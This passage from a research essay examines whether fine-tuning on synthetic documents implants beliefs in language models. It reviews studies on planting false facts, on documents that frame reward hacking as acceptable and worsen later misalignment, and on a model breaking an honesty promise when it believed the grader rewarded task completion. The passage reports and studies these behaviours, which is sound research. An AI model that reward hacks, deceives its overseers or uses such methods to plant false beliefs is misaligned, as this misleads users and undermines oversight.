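A reader who understood a document would treat its claim differently if the first line warned that the claim was false. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that someone had inserted the text into training data to make models believe something false. In another version, the warning also summarised the false account and identified its errors.

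The warnings weakened belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the more plausible claims. The model could understand the warnings, since it easily recognised the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy. But after training on tens of thousands of these documents, it still behaved as though their claims were true.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model learned what the documents said, because they said not to believe the claim. A likely reason is that the model is trained to predict the next token, and to predict the rest of a document it has to make the claim more probable. Every synthetic document about the subject carried a warning, so training hardly ever penalised the model for applying the claim to text without one. In the chatbot experiments, GPT-3 did learn to prefer the more reliable of two news sources, but its training data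 included demonstrations of which source was right.

Slocum and colleagues did prevent the belief from forming with one change. They replaced the documents with conversations, each beginning with a description of the false account and an instruction to pretend it was true. Without that opening, the trained model no longer behaved as though the claim were true. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

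Another explanation is that the model could predict the conversations from the instruction, so training changed its weights little, as with Park and colleagues' question-answer pairs. This is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the longer warning also summarised the false account but had little effect on plausible claims.

These documents still asserted the claim after the warning. A more direct test of denial would use documents that argue against the claim throughout. If a model trained on them came to assert the claim, it would have learned to associate the words in the claim without learning how the documents related them.

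### When an implanted belief has to affect later training

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief can change what a model learns from later training, which ordinary questions do not measure. They started from the finding that models which learn to reward hack, meaning that they exploit flaws in a test to score well without doing the task, can also become deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations. A prompt during training that describes reward hacking as acceptable can prevent this. They asked whether first training the model on documents with the same message would work as well.

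Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then passed tests similar to those of Slocum and colleagues. It endorsed the claim, applied it in related tasks, defended it in debate, and judged its own reward hacking more favourably than the original model did.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with tests that the model could cheat. Models that had seen neither the documents nor the reassuring message in the prompt ended with misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36. Models first trained on the documents ended with scores of 0.37 to 0.55, so the documents appeared to make misalignment worse. When the prompt included the reassuring message, scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

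By the working definition, this is evidence against declarative knowledge, because the information changed what the model learned when it was in the prompt but didn't have the same effect when it was in the weights. The comparison isn't exact, since the prompt gave permission for a particular task while the documents made a general claim. Whether reward hacking is acceptable is also partly a question of values.

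Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment, though they were meant to deny it. Mentioning the two together would have that effect, and a text explaining why reward hacking is not a sign of misalignment has to mention both. They did not isolate this mechanism, but another experiment fits it. When the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that later learned to reward hack also adopted those views. The documents could therefore create a new association, even though they did not reliably override the existing one between reward hacking and misalignment.

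### Broad coverage or one flexible fact?

A model trained on recipes, manuals, safety advice and budgets might pass tests on all of these because it has a single representation of the baking temperature and uses it wherever the temperature matters. Or it might have learned a separate association from each kind of document, tied to documents of that kind. Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with its other knowledge. But more variety also makes some of the documents more likely to resemble the test.

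One of their results hints that the change inside the model can be simple. They usually trained added weights of rank 64, which can change each weight matrix in up to 64 independent directions. With rank 1, which allows only one direction per matrix, a single pass through the documents worked much less well, but ten passes implanted the claims strongly. Thousands of unrelated associations would be hard to fit into such a small change. But this does not establish that the model had one representation of the fact, because a network has many matrices, and a small shift in several of them can affect a wide range of answers.

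Some studies have tested whether models can use what they learn in ways the training documents did not show. None of the documents generated with EntiGraph discussed two source texts together, but the model Yang and colleagues trained on them could compare a journalist's articles on American dentistry and on the film *Fight Club*. This was a single example, and the comparison was rather vague. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments with documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack without demonstrating it. Training on these could raise or lower the amount of reward hacking, so the model had not simply copied examples of the behaviour.

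In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on matched sets of documents. One set implied that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the opposite. Both sets covered the same parties and preferences, so exposure to these topics alone cannot explain a difference between the copies.

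The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. For a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the other copy. For an earlier version, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent. If the documents had taught the behaviour directly, they should have affected both versions about equally. The later version seems to have combined what it learned about the grader with a stronger tendency to do what graders reward, although it may also have learned more from the documents.

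A more systematic test would remove one whole class of use from every document. For the cake claim, the procedure could be:

1. Generate documents of many kinds, but exclude anything about money, including prices, energy bills, repairs and budgets.
2. Generate a second set that covers money but excludes computer code, with the same number of documents and equally varied genres.
3. Train a separate copy of the same model on each set.
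4. Ask both copies for a bakery's maintenance budget and for code to control an oven.
5. Compare their answers with those of the original model, with and without the claim in its prompt.

If a copy has one flexible representation of the temperature, it should do about as well on the use missing from its documents as the other copy, which was trained on that use, and about as well as the original model with the claim in its prompt. If it has learned separate associations, it should do well only on the use its documents covered. Budgets may simply be harder than code, so the two copies need to be compared on the same use.

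The filtering also has to exclude intermediate steps. If an equipment manual states that cakes wear out ovens quickly, the model can work out a higher repair budget without using the temperature. The withheld uses should also vary in how closely they resemble the uses covered in training, because a model might manage a similar one and fail on a more distant one. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that when models were trained on political conversations, their views shifted less on questions further in meaning from the training data.

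Each copy of a model should be trained on only one claim, because a model can learn how to use facts from documents about other facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single Qwen3-8B model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document. They then put new facts in the model's prompt and measured how often it acted on them without citing the prompt. The rate rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. For most kinds of fact, the trained model used a new fact in indirect reasoning almost as often as a model trained on 10,000 documents about that fact alone, though it abandoned the fact more easily when challenged.

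The new facts were in the prompt, so these results do not show what the model had stored about them in its weights. But a model trained on many claims could learn from documents about one claim how to work out a budget from another claim. To test this, an experimenter could train one copy of the model on documents about the cake claim alone, and another on those documents plus budget documents about unrelated claims. If only the second copy could work out the bakery's budget, it would have learned the fact from the cake documents and how to use it from the others.
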